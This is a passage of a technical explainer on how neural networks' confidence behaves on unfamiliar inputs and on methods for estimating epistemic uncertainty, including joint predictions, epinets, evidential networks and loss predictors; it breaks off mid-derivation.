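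One study measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. It then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and a constant prediction. Across eight datasets of images and text, the network's predictions were closer to the constant on the less familiar data. That data included inputs with added noise, sketches of known objects and reviews by new customers. The networks tested included convolutional networks and a transformer.

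To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, which weakens the text result. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

Their explanation is similar to the one for the filter. The weights in the later layers respond mostly to a few directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants each layer adds dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the features near the end of a network with zeros, the output was indeed close to the optimal constant.

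The constant can also be a confident prediction. It gives each class a probability of 0.1 if ten classes are equally common in the training data, but it gives "healthy" a probability of 0.95 if 95% of the training scans show healthy patients. A network whose predictions move towards this constant on unfamiliar scans becomes more confident that the patients are healthy, when its confidence should fall.

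Kang and colleagues show how to choose the training task so that the constant prediction is a cautious answer. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining has the highest reward in the constant prediction. On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data, while an ordinary classifier almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

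### When each account holds

The ReLU theorem and the two later papers describe different kinds of input. Magnifying an input also magnifies its final features, which raises s in the formula above, whereas replacing it with an unrelated image usually lowers s. Pearce and colleagues argue that drawings of one- and two-dimensional examples, like networks A and B, are misleading because the only obvious way to make an outlier in them is to move outwards, while an image can be unfamiliar in many other ways. Kang and colleagues' formal analysis assumes that all inputs have a length of at most 1, which excludes the theorem's magnified inputs.

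If the classes in the training data were roughly balanced, a user can therefore expect confidence to fall on unrelated images that nobody has tampered with. There are several known exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered to fool a network produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits and moved the predictions away from the constant. The CIFAR-10 network in the table above was also more confident about blurred noise than about house numbers.

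Confidence also fails to flag an unfamiliar input if the network responds to it as it would to a familiar one. Pearce and colleagues estimated how common this is by training an 18-layer network on each of five datasets and testing it on the other four. The average AUROC, using self-entropy, was 0.88. They attributed 0.07 of the shortfall from a perfect score to unfamiliar inputs whose final features overlap with those of training inputs, and 0.04 to the way the softmax turns features into probabilities. Reinterpreting the last layer therefore could not have removed most of the shortfall, because the overlapping features did not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from training inputs.

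The same test on networks pretrained on ImageNet gave an average AUROC above 0.99. Pretraining probably helps preserve differences between images, but these networks also had an easier task. They had to separate satellite photographs, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants, which differ from each other more obviously than CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-100. Pearce and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to unrelated datasets and do not show that the probabilities are calibrated.

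### Shortcut features

Inputs unlike the training data are hardest to catch when they contain a familiar feature for an unfamiliar reason. Suppose a network is trained to tell wolves from dogs on equal numbers of each, with 98% of the wolves standing in snow and 98% of the dogs standing on grass. The network could classify by the background alone, giving "wolf" a probability of 0.98 for snow and 0.02 for grass.

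On test photographs from the same source, this network is right 98% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.098. Its behaviour elsewhere depends on where the photographs come from:

| Photographs | Confidence | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 0.98 | 98% | 0.098 |
| Wolves in a new snowy region | 0.98 | 100% | 0.020 |
| Dogs in the snow | 0.98 | 0% | 3.91 |

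The network's loss is lower on the new wolves than on the test set, although it has learned nothing about wolves. Someone who tested it only on these out-of-distribution photographs would conclude that it works well on unfamiliar ones. The dogs in the snow reveal the problem, but only if they are labeled, because the network's confidence is 0.98 in all three rows. A useful test set for such a task therefore includes each class with the background that usually goes with the other.

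Kang and colleagues may have found a real example. They trained a network to estimate people's ages, with a margin of error, from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, as expected, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not test this.

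### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A network that scores well on a test set can still perform poorly on other data. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, describes a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on pictures like its training data but fell to about 36% on some other datasets from the same region. These figures come from a 2020 study, so they are not evidence about the newest networks, but they show that a large and varied training set does not by itself prevent such a drop.

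The article does not give the network's confidence on the new pictures. The gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 61 percentage points if confidence had stayed at 0.97, but a fall in confidence along with the accuracy would have given users some warning. Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, a Polish article that gives the University of Exeter as its source, quotes Murray as saying that a wildlife model can perform badly and still seem very sure of its conclusions, though this is an expert's opinion and not a measurement.

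O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also cite a comparison on six medical imaging datasets, in which better results on out-of-distribution data did not lead to better detection of mistakes on familiar data. A score that does well on one of these tasks therefore needs testing on the other. They mainly recommend evaluating a network on labelled data from the place where it will be used, and they suggest online tools that let people try a published model on their own images before adopting it.

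A single number can mislead even when it is measured only on out-of-distribution data. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studies networks that predict numerical properties of groups of atoms. Some were pretrained on less accurate data before training on accurate data, and others trained only on accurate data. On out-of-distribution inputs, the pretrained networks were better at ranking their predictions from most to least reliable, starting from the first round of training on accurate data.

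But their calibration deteriorated much faster. Within 100 rounds, the calibration error of their aleatoric uncertainty rose to about 80 on one kind of unfamiliar data and 200 on another. For the other networks, it was 14 and 70 after 300 rounds. These errors are on a different scale from ECE because the task is regression. The epistemic part of the uncertainty did not deteriorate in the same way. An evaluation of a classifier should therefore record both the AUROC and the average confidence on unfamiliar inputs, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

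The newest of these results do not directly measure how confident the leading image and language models of 2026 are on unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence on classifiers is still *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compared six algorithms on synthetic data.

### Training on noise and outliers

Since the ordinary loss ignores unfamiliar inputs, an obvious remedy is to add some of them to the training data. Hein and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss has an extra term:

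total loss = average log loss on training data + λ × average ln(confidence) on noise

The extra term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. The number λ sets its weight, and they used λ = 1. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) goes further. It first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence, within the limit of 0.3 per pixel, and then penalises the confidence on the altered image. These were the average confidences for the networks trained on CIFAR-10:

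| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blurred noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Altered noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The test errors were 8.9%, 8.9% and 8.4%, so neither method made the network less accurate. Both removed the unwarranted confidence on noise and lowered it on house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training. But neither changed confidence on the photographs of other objects or of classrooms, which look more like CIFAR-10, so a user who tested only on noise would miss the remaining problem.

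The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. Every ACET network reached 99.9% confidence on noise that was magnified enough. The median magnification needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 times for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 times for CIFAR-100.

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which uses large existing image datasets instead of noise (*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, 2018). Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it requires no assumptions about which unfamiliar images will turn up. Their own results favor real images, however, because training on noise did little to lower confidence on other photographs. But to use real images, someone has to find a large collection that contains none of the network's classes, and a network trained on one collection may still be confident about images unlike those in it.

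### Warming up on random noise

A newer method uses noise only before the real training begins. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, argue that part of the overconfidence comes from the network's random initial weights. They found that untrained networks already favour some classes with high confidence.

Their remedy is a short warm-up:

1. Draw random images in which each pixel value comes from a normal distribution.
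2. Give each image a random label that has no connection with it, and draw new images and labels at every step.
3. Train the network on these pairs as usual. Since the labels are unpredictable, the best it can do is give every class the same probability.
4. Train it on the real data without any further noise.

Cheon and Paik tried this on fully connected networks with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. The warm-up lowered the calibration error in every condition they examined, most of all for deep networks trained on little data. In their main comparison, it also lowered the test loss and raised the accuracy. With house numbers as the unfamiliar data, networks with the warm-up were less confident and had a higher AUROC than those without it. The difference was statistically significant over ten networks of each kind.

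*Nature Machine Intelligence* published this work online on 9 April 2026 under the title *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, a press release from KAIST, the South Korean university where the research took place. The results above come from the earlier preprint, in which Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks. They expect the method to work on large models too, but they did not test this in the preprint.

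CEDA and ACET also did well on house numbers, but failed on photographs closer to CIFAR-10. A user would want to see results on such photographs, and on known classes in new surroundings, before relying on the warm-up. The ReLU theorem still applies to a network trained with the warm-up, because it depends on the network's form rather than how its training began.

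## Telling an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one

Even if a network's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, low confidence alone does not show that an input is unfamiliar. A network may give a photograph a probability of 0.5 for "horse" and 0.5 for "dog" because the photograph is ambiguous, or because it is unlike anything in the training data. The log loss on one label cannot distinguish these cases, but the log loss on several labels predicted together can.

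### Marginal and joint predictions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A network predicts how a random person would label the drawing, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. This is a marginal prediction, because it covers one label at a time. It is correct if half of all people see a duck, but it is also sensible if everyone sees the same animal and the network has had too little data to learn which.

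A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of labels. These are the joint predictions for two people who label the same drawing:

| Labels | People disagree | Data are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In both columns, each person alone has a 0.5 chance of answering "duck". Once one person has answered "duck", the chance that the other does too stays at 0.5 if people disagree, but rises to 1 if data are missing. A joint prediction therefore shows whether another label would change the network's answer.

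Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, make the same point with coins. One model treats a coin as fair, and another treats it as either two-headed or two-tailed with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.69 on one toss, whatever the result. An average of such losses cannot separate them, but the loss on ten tosses predicted jointly can. The table adds a third model, which treats every possible bias as equally likely:

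| Model of the coin | Loss on one toss | Joint loss on ten heads | Joint loss on five heads and five tails, in a given order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.69 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.69 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Any bias equally likely | 0.69 | 2.40 | 7.93 |

The joint loss equals the sum of the losses a model would have if it were updated on each result before predicting the next one. After one head, the two-headed-or-two-tailed model gives heads a probability of 1, so the other nine heads add no loss. The fair-coin model's prediction stays the same after every toss, so each toss adds 0.69. The fair-coin model does best on the mixed sequence in the last column, which shows that joint loss also penalizes unwarranted uncertainty.

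An ordinary network outputs only marginal predictions. To get a joint prediction, a user has to multiply them, which treats the labels as independent, as the fair-coin model does. The network cannot represent uncertainty caused by a lack of data, and doing so would not lower its ordinary loss.

### Decisions that depend on joint predictions

The difference matters to anyone who can act on what they learn. Suppose a player earns a point for each head in ten tosses and can choose before each toss between a fair coin and one that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Tossing only the fair coin earns 5 points on average. Starting with the unknown coin, then keeping it after a head or switching to the fair coin after a tail, earns 7.25. The marginal prediction for each coin is a 50% chance of heads, so these predictions alone give the player no reason to try the unknown one.

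*Epistemic Neural Networks*, by Osband and colleagues, proves that a model can have the lowest possible marginal loss and still do no better than random guessing in decisions that depend on several outcomes together. The smallest case in the proof amounts to a game with two tosses of a coin that has either two heads or two tails. A player who doesn't know which coin it is guesses both results in advance, and wins if exactly one guess is right. Guessing one head and one tail always wins, because both tosses give the same result. But a player who multiplies the marginal predictions gives every pair of results a probability of 0.25, so every pair of guesses seems to have an even chance of winning. That player can only choose at random, and wins half the time.

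The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. In the proof's longer games, which have n labels, the best choice earns 1 and a random choice earns 1 − 1/n, so the gap between them shrinks as n grows. The marginal loss, still 0.69 per toss, is small only compared with what the data allow.

The other theorem is a guarantee. For any decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the action that looks best under a model's joint prediction satisfies

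expected reward ≥ best possible expected reward − √(2 × excess joint loss)

The excess is the model's expected joint loss minus that of the best joint prediction the training data allow. If the excess is 0.005, the decision falls short of the best one by at most 0.1. If it is 0.5, the shortfall can be as large as 1, the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee is useful only when joint predictions are very accurate. In the two-toss game, multiplying the marginals gives an excess of 0.69, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

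### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to find out how well existing methods make joint predictions. It uses artificial problems with two classes, for which the researchers know the true probabilities:

1. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigns class probabilities to points in a plane. A temperature controls how noisy the labels are.
2. The testbed draws between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, and the method under test trains on them.
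3. The trained model predicts the labels of new points, both singly and ten at a time. Its score is its log loss minus the loss of the true probabilities.

After tuning, the seven methods had these average results:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 7.8% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 7.9% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
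| Dropout | 79.3% | 8.0% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 7.9% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 8.1% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 8.5% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 8.2% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods differ little in accuracy, calibration error or loss on one label, but their loss on ten labels ranges from 0.95 to 1.38. For the first four methods, the loss on ten labels is slightly more than ten times the loss on one, roughly what independent predictions would give. Langevin sampling, which draws many plausible sets of weights, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. The two kinds of ensemble differ only in that one adds a fixed random function to each member's output. Adding this function helped most when training data were scarce, and it helped more when more labels were predicted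 together.

Osband and colleagues then had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, leaving out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. Over 50,000 choices, the total reward a method missed was highly correlated with its joint loss on ten labels, but not significantly correlated with its loss on one. The ranking of methods by joint loss changed little when the researchers varied the width and activation function of the network that generates the data.

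This is good evidence that marginal loss can miss differences that affect decisions. It is weaker evidence about which method to use on photographs, because the test problems are tiny and were generated by networks much like the ones being tested. Members of the same team had also developed the hypermodel and the prior functions, the two methods that did well with less compute.

### The epinet

A network needs some source of variation to make joint predictions that are more than products of marginal ones. Osband and colleagues provide it with an extra random input z, the epistemic index. The joint prediction for several inputs is then

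P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

For the drawing, the network might output "duck" whenever z is positive and "rabbit" whenever it is negative. Averaging over z gives the table's column for missing data. If the network instead outputs 0.5 for every z, the average gives the column for disagreement. An ensemble also fits this scheme, with z specifying which member to use.

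The epinet is a small network that adds such an index to an existing classifier. It is of practical interest because it does not require retraining the classifier. Osband and colleagues applied it to ImageNet as follows:

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Pass the network's final features for an image, together with an index of 30 random numbers, to a small network with 50 hidden units.
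3. Add the output of a prior network, which also depends on the index but has random weights that never change.
4. Add the result to the original logits, and train only the small network, using the ordinary log loss and fresh values of the index at each step.
5. To make a prediction, run the original network once and the epinet for 1,000 values of the index.

The ordinary loss cannot reward a network for representing a lack of data, but it is enough here because the variation comes from the prior network. Training adjusts the small network until the sum fits the training data for all likely values of the index, which removes much of the variation on that data. The variation can remain where no data constrain the output. Osband and colleagues prove that this method reproduces exact Bayesian inference for linear regression as the index gets longer, provided that the training loss also includes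 suitable random noise. They have no such proof for deep classifiers.

On ImageNet, the epinet hardly changed the error rate or marginal loss of networks with 50 to 200 layers. But its joint loss was far lower than that of an ensemble of 100 networks with 50 layers each. The smallest network and its epinet together had fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble. The epinet also beat dropout and three other single-network methods, which the researchers had tuned for joint loss. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar. The epinet's performance depends on the scale of the prior network, and it deteriorated quickly on ImageNet when that scale was too large.

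### Which inputs to predict together

Joint loss is harder to measure on photographs than on coins. Learning the label of one random photograph gives almost no information about the label of another, so their labels are nearly independent and a joint prediction adds little to the marginal ones. A test would need very large groups of inputs to reveal a difference, and Osband and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with group size.

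Dyadic sampling is a shortcut that picks two images, draws ten times from the pair with replacement, and measures the joint loss on the resulting group of ten. The labels within the group are strongly related because the same image appears several times. A method could exploit exact repetition, but the epinet kept its large advantage when the test was repeated with randomly cropped and flipped copies.

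However, the test does not show whether a method separates ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. ImageNet has one label per image, so every copy of an image gets the same label. If people are evenly split between two labels for a photograph and it appears five times in a group, a model that correctly treats the labels as independent has a loss of 5 × 0.69 = 3.47 on those copies. A model that treats the photograph as unfamiliar, and predicts that all five labels will agree, has a loss of 0.69. A fairer test would label each copy with a different person's answer, which is possible with CIFAR-10H because it has about 51 judgments per image. The ImageNet test also contains no inputs from other sources, so it does not show how an epinet would respond to the bicycle.

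### Networks that output their own uncertainty

Some researchers train the network itself to output its epistemic uncertainty, instead of training a second model to predict the network's excess loss. In 2018, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed evidential networks for this purpose, and Malinin and Gales proposed prior networks. Both output a distribution over possible probability vectors, called a second-order distribution.

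The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each class. The average probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means a more concentrated distribution. For a coin, the parameters (1, 1) make every bias equally likely, while (100, 100) put nearly all the weight close to 0.5. Both give heads an average probability of 0.5, but their sums differ, so in principle the sum can show how much evidence there is.

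The difficulty is to train the parameters from labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine a common approach, which averages an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution Q:

loss(Q, y) = average of L(θ, y) over probability vectors θ drawn from Q

Here L is the log loss or the squared error. Both are convex functions of θ, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average θ is never higher than the average loss over all θ. Concentrating Q on its average therefore never raises the loss, and usually lowers it. For one toss of a coin and the log loss, these are the results for four outputs with the same average:

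| Parameters | Spread around 0.5 | Loss on heads or tails |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Flat | 1.00 |
| (2, 2) | Wide | 0.83 |
| (100, 100) | Narrow | 0.70 |
| All weight on 0.5 | None | 0.69 |

The marginal log loss is the same whether the output describes a fair coin or an unknown one, but this loss is lowest when the output is fully certain. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the output with the lowest total loss puts all its weight on 0.7. The best output is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, and after a single toss that lands heads, it is complete certainty that the coin is two-headed. Because the best output is fully certain at every sample size, its certainty carries no information about the amount of data.

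### Priors and regularisation

Designers of these networks already had a remedy, which is to penalise concentrated outputs. They add a term to the loss for each example:

loss(Q, y) + λ × KL(Q‖flat distribution)

This resembles Bayesian inference, in which a prior prevents a few observations from producing certainty. Bengs and colleagues object that Bayesian inference applies the prior once for the whole dataset, while this loss applies it again with every example, so the prior's influence never fades as data accumulate.

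For a coin and the log loss, the general solution they give leads to a simple formula. If a share p of the tosses are heads, the best parameters are

(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1 − p)/λ)

The output does not depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 1 and half the tosses heads, it is (1.5, 1.5) after ten tosses and after a million. Bayesian inference from a flat prior would give (6, 6) after ten and (500,001, 500,001) after a million. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that the output never becomes certain if λ is large, and that the false certainty returns if λ is small. Their proofs do not cover a range of values in between.

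Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would reproduce the Bayesian answer exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink with the sample size, but point out that the uncertainty would then depend on an outside setting. This hardly matters for a coin, whose tosses are easy to count. But the relevant count for a photograph is the number of training images that resemble it, which is close to what the epistemic uncertainty should express in the first place.

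The simulations are less convincing than the algebra. For λ between 0.1 and 10, the uncertainty fell steadily between 10 and 100,000 tosses, as it would if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. With λ = 1 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the remaining spread was equivalent to about nine equally likely values out of 1,000. That is reasonable, since the sampling error of the share of heads is about 0.16 percentage points.

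### Why no loss on single labels can work

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether a better loss function could solve this problem. A model minimises its expected log loss only by reporting the probabilities it actually holds, and they look for a loss that does the same for second-order distributions. They conclude that there seems to be none. Their theorems depend on conditions that, as they acknowledge, do not cover every case, but the same conclusion can be reached more directly from the definition of the expected loss.

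Suppose a model holds the second-order distribution Q and reports some distribution R. For a coin, its expected loss is

(average probability of heads under Q) × loss(R, heads) + (average probability of tails under Q) × loss(R, tails)

Only the averages of Q appear in this formula. These are the same whether Q puts all its probability on the coin being fair or spreads it evenly over every possible bias, so every report R has the same expected loss in both cases. No loss function can therefore make a different report uniquely best in each case.

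According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem is that labels are samples from an input's true class probabilities, but nobody observes samples of those probabilities themselves, because each input has only one true set. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which then influences the model's uncertainty estimates. The epinet is consistent with this, since its variation comes from a fixed random network.

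Joint loss avoids the argument because it scores several labels together. The probability of two heads depends on the average squared probability of heads, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 1/3 if every bias is equally likely. But joint loss still requires a prior. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that is certain of 0.7 has the lowest expected joint loss, even if that certainty was a lucky guess. Joint loss favours a model whose uncertainty is well founded only on average over many unknown coins, and somebody has to decide which coins to include. In the Neural Testbed, the random networks that generate the problems serve as the prior.

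### A test of six methods

The six methods tested in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) were all reasonably well calibrated on test data but behaved very differently away from it. The data were points in a plane from two overlapping classes, and the researchers knew the true class probabilities. Four of the methods were neural: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss meant to preserve epistemic uncertainty, an evidential network and dropout. The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, were nonparametric Bayesian models. Each method produced a class probability and, as its measure of uncertainty, a standard deviation for that probability.

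As the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points, the average uncertainty on test data fell or stayed level for five of the six. It rose for the evidential network, which violates the most basic requirement that Bengs and colleagues set for such a measure.

The researchers then tested inputs 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre, far outside the training data, most of which lay within 30 units. The neural methods mostly gave one class a probability near 1, with an uncertainty near 0, and the exceptions were too erratic to be a usable warning. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 and a high uncertainty. The mixture model's uncertainty was also high, but its probability moved towards 1 with more training data, possibly because of numerical errors.

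On one of the two datasets, the neural methods' probabilities closely matched the true ones in the sparse outer part of the test data. They would have had a low loss on labelled examples there, even though they had little evidence for their answers and had only extrapolated in the right direction.

In a further experiment, both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Under suitable settings, the evidential network output 0.5 far from the data, but its uncertainty there was still close to zero. In terms of the coins, it gave an unknown coin the output appropriate for a coin known to be fair. The other three neural methods gave probabilities that varied widely with their settings and with the direction from the centre.

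The researchers attribute much of this to the way ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. Replacing the ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes made the uncertainty of the two ensembles and the evidential network rise far from the data, but not reliably. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three simple datasets, and they did not test an epinet or an ensemble with prior functions. They recommend that scientists build artificial data resembling their own, with known probabilities, and check how a method behaves on it before trusting its uncertainty estimates.

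## Predicting the loss of each input

A developer can train a second model, called a loss predictor, to estimate a classifier's loss on an input before the label arrives. Anyone with labelled examples can compute the classifier's loss on each one, and the second model learns to predict that loss from the input alone. The loss predictor can succeed only if the classifier's mistakes follow some pattern that the classifier's own probabilities don't reflect.

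### True-class probability

Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 0.9. If that class is right, the loss is 0.11. If it is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.3. The confidence is 0.9 in both cases, but the loss differs because it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) argue in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that a confidence score should estimate the true-class probability. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can have more. A value below 1/K guarantees a mistake, because some other class must have more than 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, with ten classes and a true-class probability of 0.3, the prediction is right if the other nine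 classes share the remaining 0.7 evenly, but wrong if one of them has 0.6.

On CIFAR-10, the true-class probabilities of correct and incorrect predictions hardly overlapped. But computing these probabilities requires the labels, so a score for new inputs has to rely on a second model's estimate.

### ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues' second model, ConfidNet, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with the log loss as usual, then freeze it.
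2. Run it on the training images and record the probability it gives to each correct class.
3. Pass the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer to a small network with five fully connected layers, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Train this network to match the recorded probabilities, using the squared error.
4. Copy the layers that produce the features, and train the copy further for confidence alone. The original classifier still makes the predictions, so its accuracy stays the same.

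Squared error is lowest when ConfidNet outputs the average true-class probability of inputs that look alike. In the earlier example of the disputed photograph, the two labels are equally likely, but an overconfident network gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The ideal ConfidNet output is then 0.5, which is a useful warning. But the negative logarithm of 0.5 is 0.69, while the expected loss is 2.31. The output can therefore rank inputs, but it does not convert directly into an expected loss.

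These are the results for detecting misclassified test images. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that really are mistakes, averaged over the possible thresholds:

| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision, confidence | Precision, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (one hidden layer) | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
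| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |

ConfidNet is better in every row, but its AUROC is at most 0.01 higher. On CIFAR-10, averaging many runs of the classifier with random units switched off (dropout) did almost exactly as well. Training the second network to predict only "right" or "wrong" lowered the precision on CIFAR-10 from 0.499 to 0.480, perhaps because mistakes are rare and a probability carries more information about each example. According to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), making ConfidNet deeper doesn't improve it further.

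The choice of training examples matters more. A classifier gets most of its own training images right, so they contain few mistakes to learn from. The CIFAR-100 network was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of its validation images. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data. This helped slightly on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST the precision fell from 0.573 to 0.334. The MNIST classifier was so accurate that the small held-out set contained no more mistakes than the much larger training set.

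### A head that ranks losses

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, had a different purpose. In active learning, developers choose which unlabelled images to pay people to label, and an image with a high predicted loss is a good candidate. Their loss predictor is a small extra branch, or head, which trains along with the main network:

1. Take the features from several intermediate layers, average each set over the image and compress it to 128 numbers.
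2. Join these numbers and pass them through a last layer that outputs one number, the predicted loss.
3. At every training step, compute the real losses of the current examples and group the examples into pairs.
4. For each pair, add a penalty to the main network's loss unless the example with the higher real loss also has a predicted loss at least 1 higher:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (prediction for the harder example − prediction for the easier one))

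If the real losses are 2.0 and 0.5, predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 put the pair in the right order but by a margin of only 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Swapping the two predictions raises it to 1.5. The real losses affect the penalty only through their order. Yoo and Kweon first tried the squared error, but real losses shrink as the main network learns, and the head mostly followed this overall decline. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) extended the comparison from pairs to whole lists.

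The head correctly ordered about 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images by loss, where guessing would give 50%. But it was only slightly more useful than self-entropy for choosing which images to label. After the last round of labelling, the classifier's accuracy was 91.0% with images chosen by predicted loss, 90.6% with images chosen by self-entropy and 87.6% with images chosen at random.

The head helped more in locating people's joints in photographs. The network doesn't output class probabilities for this task, so Yoo and Kweon had to construct an entropy from its heatmaps. This entropy had a correlation of 0.45 with the real loss, compared with 0.68 for the head's predictions. But the head's outputs have no fixed scale. A predicted loss of 2 doesn't mean an expected log loss of 2, so a user can't compare it with the self-entropy or subtract anything from it.

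### Subtracting the irreducible loss

Only the reducible part of an expected loss is a reason to collect more data. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, which stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, try to isolate it:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled examples that it has not trained on, and record the loss on each.
2. Train a second model e(x) to predict these losses, using the squared error.
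3. Obtain an estimate a(x) of the irreducible loss, the entropy of the true class probabilities.
4. Use e(x) − a(x) as the epistemic uncertainty.

For the disputed photograph, the overconfident network's expected loss exceeds the irreducible 0.69 by about 1.6. This excess is due to its overconfidence, and would be zero for a network that gives each label a probability of 0.5.

Step 3 is difficult because estimating a(x) requires repeated labels or an assumption, while one label per input is enough to train e(x). This is consistent with the earlier argument that no loss on single labels can teach a network its epistemic uncertainty. If the labels contain no noise, a(x) is zero. If nobody can estimate the noise, Lahlou and colleagues also set a(x) to zero and treat e(x) as a pessimistic estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable for ranking inputs that are about equally noisy, but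 it would not distinguish a blurred image of a horse from an image of an unfamiliar horse.

The main argument for predicting errors directly is that disagreement among models doesn't reveal mistakes they share. If every network in an ensemble fails in the same way on some kind of input, their disagreement is low even though the loss is high. A model trained on actual errors can learn to predict that high loss.

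They also warn against training e(x) on the classifier's own training examples, because it would underestimate the uncertainty on new ones. The MNIST result is compatible with this warning, because ConfidNet only had to rank predictions, and a ranking can be good even if every estimate is too optimistic. Someone who needs the size of the loss should train e(x) on held-out examples, and on enough of them to include a fair number of mistakes.

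### How far self-entropy can be wrong

For two classes, the error of the self-entropy, the baseline for any loss predictor, has a simple formula. Write p for the probability the network gives to class 1 and p* for the true one. The expected loss is

−p* ln p − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p)

The self-entropy H(p) is the same expression with p in place of p*. Subtracting it leaves

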